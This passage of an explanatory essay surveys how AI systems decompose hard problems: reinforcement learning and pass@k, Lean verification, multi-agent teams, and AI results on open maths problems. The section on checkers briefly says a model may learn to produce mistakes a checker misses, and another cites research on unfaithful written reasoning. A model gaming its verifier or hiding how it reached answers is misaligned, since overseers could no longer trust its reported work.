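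Models can also handle much larger decompositions when they are given the ideas. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) translated the main results of two research papers into Lean by proving 258 lemmas and theorems. It worked from the published arguments, so the result doesn't show that a model could have found those arguments itself.

### Does reinforcement learning find new methods?

If training only makes a model produce its existing solutions more often, repeating the loop may never lead to a new idea. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on language models trained with automatic rewards, such as those for a correct final answer or a program that passes its tests. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

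In a made-up example, a model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1% before training. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 3% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model can't average above 50%, while the original model averages about 96% because it almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second.

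Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell. On another test, the problems a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the original model could solve.

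Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. On the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions, the original model produced 25 correct answers, and the researchers found valid reasoning behind 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible.

Other groups have found exceptions. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained model of the same size outperformed the original on a hard mathematics test at every number of attempts tried, although the paper attributes much of the improvement in mathematics to abilities the original already had. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training greatly improved a small model on many kinds of problem, including logic puzzles. But it measured success on a single attempt, and some of the gain on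 easy puzzles came from learning the required answer format, so these results don't show whether the model acquired new methods.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a more controlled test. One model had separately learned to recall facts from memory and to use facts given in the question. After reinforcement learning on tasks that needed both skills, it solved problems it had not solved before, and it still solved more than its earlier version when both had 512 attempts. For another model that had already trained on the combined tasks, reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent, but the earlier version caught up as the number of attempts grew. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) also found that models learned to combine familiar operations in new ways when solving a puzzle that involves reaching a target number by arithmetic.

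These findings may be compatible, because the same improvement in single steps could produce both. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right half the time, and training raises this to 95%. The original model solves a five-step problem in 3% of attempts, so it is almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts, and training seems only to have made an existing solution more likely. A 20-step problem would have taken the original model about a million attempts. After training, it succeeds in 36% of attempts, which looks like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training a model on subtasks it can solve allows it to build long solutions that it did not produce before.

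Pass@k therefore measures what a model can find in a limited number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the right solution. The difference in what can be found within a limit is still the one that matters for decomposition, because exhaustive search also finds every solution eventually.

Research on the models' internals has not settled the dispute either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear link by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed which answers a model gave without changing how it represented arithmetic errors internally. The two papers measured different things, so both could be right.

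Insight is harder to train when a solution needs one step that the model almost never proposes. Ren and colleagues sampled 32 proofs per theorem in each round of reinforcement learning. A model trained that way would almost certainly never be rewarded for a step that it proposes once in a billion attempts. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing theorems that the model could already prove some of the time. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning needs a starting model that already gives good answers often enough.

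A stronger teacher model can supply the missing step. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions did better than the original at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems at the limit of a model's ability, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised the model's success rate both on a single attempt and within 256 attempts.

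Decomposition can supply training examples when no stronger model exists to provide them. DeepSeek selected theorems that its small prover could not prove whole but could prove through lemmas, because these gave the next model examples that the small prover would rarely have produced on its own. However, a larger model had proposed the lemmas. If the copies of a model in a tree almost never propose the crucial lemma, the tree needs another way to find it before there is anything to train on.

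### What depends on the checker

All of these loops train on their own successes, so they need a reliable way to recognise success. Suppose a checker accepts every correct proof but also 2% of the wrong ones. If one attempt in 100 is correct, then 10,000 attempts produce 100 correct proofs and 198 wrong ones that pass, so about two thirds of the training data is wrong. If only one attempt in 10,000 is correct, the checker accepts about 200 wrong proofs for every correct one. The errors matter most on the hardest problems, where a new idea would be most valuable. A model may also learn to produce the kind of mistake the checker misses.

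Lean avoids nearly all of this, and it lets the provers use unreliable judgements elsewhere. When Hilbert's general model wrongly labels a lemma false, the system wastes time on a new outline but doesn't accept a wrong proof. For the same reason, a tree search can try thousands of poor lemmas.

Even so, Lean checks only the statement someone gives it. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The seemingly obvious lemma that *a* − *b* + *b* equals *a* is therefore false when *b* is larger than *a*. A person or a model has to check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

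Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification for tasks that have no automatic checker like Lean. Their example is choosing between two designs for a public transport system, where it might take ten years to find out which was better. In their experiment, the program looked up basic facts without error and always combined correct subanswers correctly. But people comparing transport designs would have to estimate costs and future demand, and decide how to weigh them. If they left out something important, the model would learn to leave it out too, and nothing in the training loop would correct the omission.

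## Language models working on subtasks

Splitting a problem can change a model's answers even without further training. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had a language model break questions into subquestions to see whether this made its written reasoning more faithful. Reasoning is faithful if the steps a model writes down are the ones that lead to its answer. It is unfaithful if, for example, a hint in the question determines the answer but the written steps never mention the hint.

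In one version, called factored decomposition, a separate call to the model answered each subquestion without seeing the rest of the problem. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that this method gave the most faithful reasoning but the least accurate answers. Having the model write and answer all the subquestions in a single text ranked between factored decomposition and ordinary step-by-step reasoning on both measures. The study covered only one model and four question-answering tasks, but the trade-off makes sense, because hiding the rest of the problem from a call removes helpful context along with misleading hints.

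### A million moves without an error

More recently, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested how far splitting can go when the context fits into a short message. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

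Earlier tests had found that leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate dropped to zero. Even a small error rate can cause this. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 36% chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle without a mistake, and practically no chance with twenty disks.

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, makes a new call to the model for every move. The call gets the rules, the current position, the previous move and this method:

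- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

Each call returns a move and the resulting position, and MAKER passes both to the next call. Each move is a self-contained subtask because the next call needs no other information about earlier moves.

MAKER also has several calls work out the same move, and accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each call is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The winning answer is then right with probability

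1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The chance of getting all *s* moves right is this number to the power *s*:

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*).

If *p* is 99.9% and there are twenty disks, a run that requires a lead of one vote, which is the same as no voting, will almost certainly fail. Requiring a lead of two gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring three gives 99.9%. Each vote added to the required lead makes an error on a given move about a thousand times less likely, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

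Voting is much less useful when each call covers more steps. If a model gets 99% of moves right and writes out 1,000 moves in one call, only about one list in 23,000 is entirely correct, so a correct list would hardly ever get a second vote. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves of the full puzzle right using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and a required lead of three votes. OpenAI's o3-mini had made fewer mistakes in preliminary tests, but gpt-4.1-mini was cheaper even with the extra votes it needed. MAKER also threw away answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words), because these often came from confused reasoning.

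The errors were not completely independent. One move took 18 votes to settle because some calls misread a list of disks. The list ran from the bottom of the peg to the top, starting with disk 14 and ending with disk 2, but these calls treated disk 14 as the top disk. If most calls had made this mistake, the wrong move would have won the vote.

Meyerson and colleagues deliberately supplied the method so that the run would test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can come up with one. MAKER showed that models can reliably follow a good, known decomposition over a very long series of steps. This weakens one objection to very large trees of assistants, that small mistakes must accumulate until the final answer is worthless.

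Voting is less useful for finding an idea. Suppose one call in 1,000 proposes the lemma that a proof needs, while the other 999 propose a familiar lemma that doesn't help. The familiar lemma will win nearly every vote. A verifier is more useful here, because one good proposal among many bad ones is enough.

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues used model calls to choose the subtasks too. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the system then split the parts again, down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging because nobody specified the splits, but long multiplication is a standard school method that the model must have seen many times in training. The system also considered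 only a handful of proposals at each step, so it would usually miss a split that the model rarely suggests.

### Which tasks benefit from a team

Most tasks are less uniform than the Towers of Hanoi, and someone has to decide how to divide them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents, which are models that work in steps and use tools such as web search:

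- A single agent does the whole task.
- In an independent team, agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with each other over several rounds.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also message each other.

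The teams usually had three agents, plus a coordinator where the design called for one. Kim and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4 and 3.7 from Anthropic. They gave every design the same total budget for reasoning, so each agent in a team had less. The average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks were as follows.

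| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

On the remaining set, the command-line tasks, centralised teams succeeded 28% of the time and single agents 34%. Each model attempted only 20 command-line tasks and 20 software tasks, so small differences on these are weak evidence.

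The financial questions divided well into separate subtasks. In an example about a merger, one agent looked at regulation and news, another at official filings, and a third at the effect on the company's operations. None of them had to wait for the others, and together they covered more sources than a single agent following one lead after another.

Crafting in Minecraft is a sequence of steps, each of which changes what is possible next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes one look-up, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the last agent did any crafting. The messages used part of the fixed budget, so a team with a larger budget might have lost less, but it would still have gained nothing from those two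 subtasks.

Kim and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the underlying effect, that extra agents help less when the single agent is better, loses statistical significance (*p* = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six sets of tasks. The rule also fails on the office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time and decentralised teams still did slightly better.

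The analysis was better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It picked the best design in 87% of cases held back for testing. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted that hybrid teams would be best at web research for all three models, and it was wrong each time. The best teams succeeded 48% to 50% of the time, while a single agent succeeded 45% of the time with GPT-5.2 and about 35% with either Gemini model. So teams can still help newer models on a task that splits reasonably well, although this check covered only one set of tasks.

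Larger teams spend more of their effort on coordination. A curve Kim and colleagues fitted to their data suggests going from three agents to six nearly triples the number of reasoning turns. In a test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) similarly found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, though token use doesn't measure the quality of the work. HCH has no such limit in theory, because each person talks to only a few copies.

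### Wrong subtasks, lost context and bad combinations

A team of capable agents can fail at different points. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a company can repay a loan, and a coordinator divides the question among several agents.

The coordinator may choose the wrong subtasks. If no agent is assigned to find out when the company's other debts fall due, every agent can answer correctly and the bank can still lose its money. The Minecraft team had a milder version of this problem, with useless subtasks that wasted resources but did no other harm. The problem was more serious when Xu and colleagues' model produced subtasks about gardening, although the real question was whether an AI was being deceptive.

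The coordinator may also choose the right subtasks but leave out context that the agents need. An agent asked for the company's annual profit might report the figure for a subsidiary with a similar name, because the coordinator knew which company the bank meant but didn't tell the agent. Finally, the coordinator may combine correct answers badly, for example by counting the same debt twice.

Kim and colleagues classified the errors in their experiments in a way that partly separates these cases. One category was failing to use information that had come up earlier. The rate of these errors was 16% to 25% for single agents, 24% for independent teams, 11% for decentralised teams and 8% for centralised teams. Dividing the work therefore doesn't necessarily lose more context than keeping it together. A single agent can overlook something in its own long record, and a coordinator combining the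 results may notice when something is missing.

Independent teams had trouble combining answers because no agent compared them. On average across all the tasks, these teams failed 63% of the time, compared with 53% for single agents. Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors grow 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones, but these figures estimate extra work from the agents' transcripts rather than the share of tasks that failed. In hybrid teams, misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments caused errors at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams, and rounding errors spread from one agent to another.

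These failures need different remedies. Better instructions can restore lost context, and a second coordinator can check how the answers were combined. Voting helps with neither if every voter works from the same incomplete message or makes the same mistake in combining the answers. Wrong subtasks are the hardest to notice because nothing in the answers shows that a question is missing, and when a problem needs a new idea, the missing question may be that idea. To find it, someone has to go back to the original problem and ask what else could affect the result.

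### Combining skills and changing strategy

The tasks in these tests mostly call for familiar methods. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can go beyond the methods they have practised. They wrote programs that generate mathematics problems from 40 templates, trained a model on some of the problems, and tested it on others that differed in a controlled way.

Some of the tests require the model to combine two skills. In one example, the model practises finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and, separately, finding the roots of polynomials. The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

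*x*^5 + *x*^3 − *x*^2 − 1 and *x*^4 − 3*x*^2 − 4.

These factor into (*x*^2 + 1)(*x*^3 − 1) and (*x*^2 + 1)(*x*^2 − 4), so the answer is *x*^2 + 1.

Other tests require a different strategy from the one used in practice. In a practice problem, the model might have to count the five-letter strings it can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts, which it can do case by case. There are 40 strings with three Cs, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130. The test problem is to count the strings of length *n* that can be made from three different letters with *n* − 1 copies of each. The number of cases now grows with *n*, but the model can subtract instead. With unlimited copies there would be 3^*n* strings, and the limit rules out only the three that repeat a single letter *n* times, so the answer is 3^*n* − 3.

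Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on 1,000 problems for each experiment. A version specialised in mathematics showed the same pattern.

After training on single skills, the model's accuracy on them often exceeded 69%. On one type of geometry problem, it rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. But accuracy on problems that combined two skills usually rose by a few points or not at all, and it did not improve on those that combined common factors and polynomial roots. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed low and was often zero. One such type gained ten points, but only because the old method still worked on some easy examples. On matrix problems, training raised accuracy by 56 points where the familiar method worked, but lowered it from 70% to 40% where a different method was better.

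Decomposition could help with problems that combine skills. A person who wants the common divisor of two polynomials can ask one assistant to factor the first, another to factor the second, and a third to find the shared factors. The string problem also has easy subtasks, such as "How many strings would there be with unlimited letters?" and "Which of those use too many copies of one letter?" But only someone who has already thought of counting too many strings and subtracting the extra ones would ask these questions. Sun and colleagues trained one model to answer whole problems, so their results don't show how well several model calls working on subtasks would do on either kind of problem.

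Their results may also depend on what they left out of training. In the earlier experiment on recalling facts and using facts from a question, a model that had learned the two skills separately did learn to combine them after reinforcement learning on tasks that needed both. OMEGA deliberately excludes such tasks from training, so a model may have to practise combining skills. Results from a small 2024 model are also weak evidence about the limits of today's models. The theorem provers that solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam competition had to combine many skills.

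Sun and colleagues also tested four larger models on harder versions of familiar problems. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini did very well on the easiest versions, but their accuracy fell towards zero on the hardest. Arithmetic mistakes were only part of the reason. When DeepSeek-R1 got one kind of matrix problem wrong, it spent about 65% of its reasoning on calculation at the easiest level but less than 40% at the hardest, where more of the rest went to guessing the answer. Its calculations were more accurate on the harder problems. Splitting the problem should help with this kind of failure, because a call that covers only one step of the calculation leaves the model little else to spend its reasoning on.

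### Sudden changes of approach

In about 38% of the incorrect responses at the easiest level, the model reached the correct answer and then replaced it after further reasoning.

This is the opposite of what some researchers hoped to see when models reconsider. DeepSeek's developers had drawn attention to "aha moments" in which a model writes something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and goes on to find the right answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for such moments in more than a million attempts at problems, using versions of models that they saved at intervals during training. They count a change of approach as an aha moment for a particular problem only if it meets three conditions:

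1. All earlier versions of the model usually failed on the problem.
2. Those versions rarely changed their approach to it.
3. The current version is right clearly more often when it changes its approach than it is overall.

If a model solves a problem in 10% of all attempts but in 40% of the attempts where it changes course, for example, the change may be helping. The conditions exclude cases where a model only writes "wait" and carries on as before.

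Most of the attempts came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the rest from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. All three models attempted mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5-1.5B also attempted sliding puzzles and cryptic crossword clues. Solving a cryptic clue often requires looking past its surface meaning. For example, "Quiet: listen differently (6)" reads like advice about listening, but "differently" is an instruction to rearrange the letters of "listen" into "silent", which means "quiet".

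The models changed their approach in about 6.3% of attempts. These changes did not become more common with training, and attempts with them were usually less accurate. Changes that met all three conditions were extremely rare. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the changes are signs of unstable reasoning rather than self-correction.

A model probably changes course more often on problems that are hard for it, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that changing course caused the errors. The models were also small. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 35% of the mathematics problems, 10% of the crossword clues and almost none of the sliding puzzles, so there were few chances to observe insight on the clues and puzzles. A larger model might change course more effectively.

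The method also detects only changes that appear in the text. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether an attempt contained a change of approach, and they recorded no change if the text lacked certain cues. If a model approached a problem in a new way but wrote down only the better solution, the method would miss the change. This is a serious limitation for a study of insight, because people often can't report any steps that led to an insight.

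Prompting a model to reconsider was more effective than waiting for it to reconsider on its own. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let a model finish an answer, then ran it again with an added message that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." They measured the model's uncertainty by how widely it spread its probability over possible next words. When uncertainty was high, reconsidering raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by 8.41 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from the second attempt's extra computation rather than from the message.

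For a tree of assistants, this suggests that the decision to try again can be a separate subtask. One program can measure how uncertain an answer is, and another call can look for a different approach, so the original solver doesn't have to detect that it is stuck. But the message contains no hint about what the new approach should be. The gains were smaller on the crosswords and sliding puzzles than on the mathematics problems, even though solving a cryptic clue often consists mostly of finding a new way to read it.

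## What AI results on open problems show

AI systems have also worked on problems that nobody had solved, unlike crossword clues and competition problems, which have known answers. In that work, the important questions are how the task was divided, how much of it was search, and who or what supplied the key idea.

### Searching over programs

In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch looked for large cap sets. In the card game Set, a cap set is a group of cards that contains no valid triple. The game has 81 cards with four features each, and its largest cap set has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards and 2^6561 possible groups. The largest cap set then known for eight features had 496 cards.

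The researchers wrote a short program rather than searching through groups of cards. The program goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one unless it completes a triple. They left only the function that sets the priorities unwritten. A language model proposed versions of this function, the program scored each by the size of the cap set it produced, and the best versions became examples for the next proposals. One version led to a cap set of 512.

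AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same method to longer programs:

1. People write a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write a second program that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a store and shows them to a language model with their scores.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scoring program tests the changed version.
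5. AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions, along with some that work differently so the search doesn't settle on one approach too early, and returns to step 2.

One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is also a 2 × 2 arrangement of smaller matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. If a program uses it at every level of a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, it needs about 10% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method.

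Finding this method required working on the 4 × 4 problem as a whole. Mathematicians have proved that 2 × 2 matrices need at least seven multiplications, so if two people split the problem into two levels and each solved one perfectly, their method would still need 49.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. People chose the representation and the score, which gave feedback on partial progress, like the clicks that show when a dial is set correctly in Simon's safe example. Most open problems have no such score. They require a proof of a general statement, and a proof checker doesn't measure how close a failed proof is to being correct.

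### From finding papers to finding proofs

Language models that write proofs had a poor start on open problems. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he had missed. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the mathematician Terence Tao then thought AI was most useful for speeding up tedious work such as literature searches.

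Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was similarly cautious in an interview with the research organisation Epoch AI. At the time, he estimated, the open problems that AI had solved were about as hard as an easy or middling olympiad problem. He said that models had not yet solved problems that required creativity, and that their ideas about deep open problems were almost always nonsense. He predicted that in the next ten years AI would not, on its own, solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

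Litt was less sure what the models were missing. He rarely has a brilliant idea that solves a problem by itself. He sometimes wakes in the night with a solution, but usually only after months of thought. He suggested that a new technique might be a hundred existing things put together, and that finding it might mainly take time. If so, many helpers could share the work of trying combinations.

In February 2026 the mathematicians who organised First Proof tested AI by giving entrants a week to prove ten research-level lemmas from the organisers' own unpublished papers, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports. An OpenAI model seemed to prove five of them and a Google DeepMind system about six. In a second round, thirty referees reviewed proofs from four systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Scientific American's *AI scores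 a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) adds that the systems produced a great deal of garbage. Mathematicians had chosen every lemma, and Litt wrote in February 2026 that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

The first AI result to change many mathematicians' minds came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and predicted that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. Timothy Gowers, who had started Polymath, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Litt said it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that Jacob Tsimerman, another mathematician, had once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed.

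Tao's view had also developed by June. *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Willison (2026), described his vision of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines divide up complex tasks. People would keep the creative parts, and AI would do most of the technical work. The results that followed make it harder to tell the creative parts from the technical ones.

### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

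In his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao listed reasons to be careful with such results. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose the cost or how much mathematicians helped, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to remove most of these uncertainties. From the 652 problems still open on his website, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed most interesting and difficult, and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help.

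A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At Astra's success rate, a solution costs about $10,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets. Counting all attempts, it solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
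|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or at least $44,000 per problem solved. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, and all 172 of these attempts failed.

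These solutions can't have come from anything like exhaustive search, because a few hundred dollars pays for checking only a tiny fraction of the possible proofs. The model must have had good heuristics for these problems. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that its four proofs for problem 126 contained three distinct arguments, and that its six disproofs of problem 74 also contained three. A single lucky guess would not explain that. The failures suggest that the model had a low chance of succeeding on most of the other problems within the budget.

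The requirement for a Lean proof may have caused some of the failures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit-distance result, whose proof takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the written proof could cite without proving.

The 3% score also soon became outdated as a measure of what AI could do. All 68 conjectures were open in August 2026, but people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a large release by OpenAI that month.

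### A proof about friends at a party

Problem 548 is a good one to examine closely because its proof is short. Erdős and Vera Sós proposed it in 1962 as a conjecture about networks, but it can also be stated in terms of guests at a party.

If ten guests at a party have more than 15 friendships among them, each has more than three friends there on average. The conjecture says that every pattern of five people linked without a loop must then occur among the guests. One such pattern is a person with four friends, which must occur because the average is above three. Another is a chain of five people, each friends with the next, and it is much less obvious that this must occur. In general, if guests have more than *k* − 2 friends on average, every linked, loop-free pattern of *k* people should occur. This is easy to prove with twice as many friendships, but for over 60 years nobody had proved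 the full statement.

GPT-6 Astra's proof puts the guests in a line and considers every possible order. In each line, go through the friends of the guest at the front, starting with the one closest to her. Call a friend "early" if the guests up to and including that friend don't yet contain the pattern with the front guest as its starting person. The proof then compares two averages over all the lines:

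- At most *k* − 2 of the front guest's friends are early.
- The front guest has more than *k* − 2 friends, because every guest is at the front equally often.

So in at least one line, some friend isn't early, which means that the pattern is there.

One way to get the first average is to build up the pattern from smaller ones. A pattern of two people is complete at the first friend, so no friend is early. The next step adds a new starting person, linked to the old one. If the old pattern is already complete before a certain friend of the front guest, swapping the two puts that friend at the front, linked to the old pattern, so the longer pattern is complete. This works for every friend except those who were early before and the one who completes the old pattern, so the step adds at most one early friend per line on average. When a pattern branches at its starting person, a different rearrangement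 joins the two branches, and it also adds at most one early friend per line on average.

Mathematicians have long used both of the proof's main tools, counting the same thing in two ways and building up from smaller cases. The new part is the choice of what to count. The conjecture doesn't mention lines of guests, just as the chessboard puzzle doesn't mention colours. Once someone has thought of the line, the rest splits into small steps that different people could check, each about one way of extending a pattern. But someone who only divided the original problem, for example by giving each helper some of the guests, would have had no reason to ask about lines.

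The proof appears to combine familiar parts into a new construction, though its relation to earlier work still needs proper study. Adamczewski and Bloom call it "surprisingly short and elegant". They also warn that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones, and that a small change to existing methods can sometimes settle even a famous problem.

The finished proof doesn't show how the model came to count early friends. The model may have tried many other quantities first. Unlike a person who wakes up with an answer, a model can leave a full transcript, so researchers can look for the steps that led up to the idea. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and the transcript may leave out the decisive choice.

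### Where the ideas came from

In other cases the source of the idea is easier to trace. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by GPT-6 Astra, which it said had cost about $2,000 in total. One showed that not every group (a kind of algebraic structure) can be approximated in a certain way by simpler, finite ones. The key step combined ideas from two papers from 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Another result, about packing balls in very high dimensions, depended on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, which OpenAI's paper did not credit to them.

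A tree of assistants could plausibly combine ideas from different papers by having a separate copy read each pair and report whether the two fit together. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, which makes about 113 billion pairs. Even at a tenth of a cent per pair, checking them all would cost $113 million. If someone can narrow the library to the 100 most promising papers, only 4,950 pairs are left. So the search for this kind of insight can be decomposed, but whether it is affordable depends on a heuristic for choosing the papers.

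OpenAI's most famous result also started from other people's work. One of the Millennium problems asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had shown that the solutions don't, because a fluid can reach infinite speed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built a solution from an infinite series of layers that produce infinite speed only in combination. But the outside force in their solution was too irregular to meet the conditions of the prize. The remaining step was to find layers that combine into a smooth force, which the AI agents seem to have done.

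People therefore chose the representation and narrowed the problem before the agents started. OpenAI split the work further by assigning separate groups of agents to the versions that would prove good behaviour and the versions that would disprove it. It also had agents try easier problems, and about 100 agents solved a version without friction in 50 hours. The agents then found the Navier–Stokes solution about 88 hours after the first ones started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem, according to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison. Agents that communicate this much work more like Polymath than like a tree of people who see only their own subtasks.

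The source of the approach is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied this, and its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

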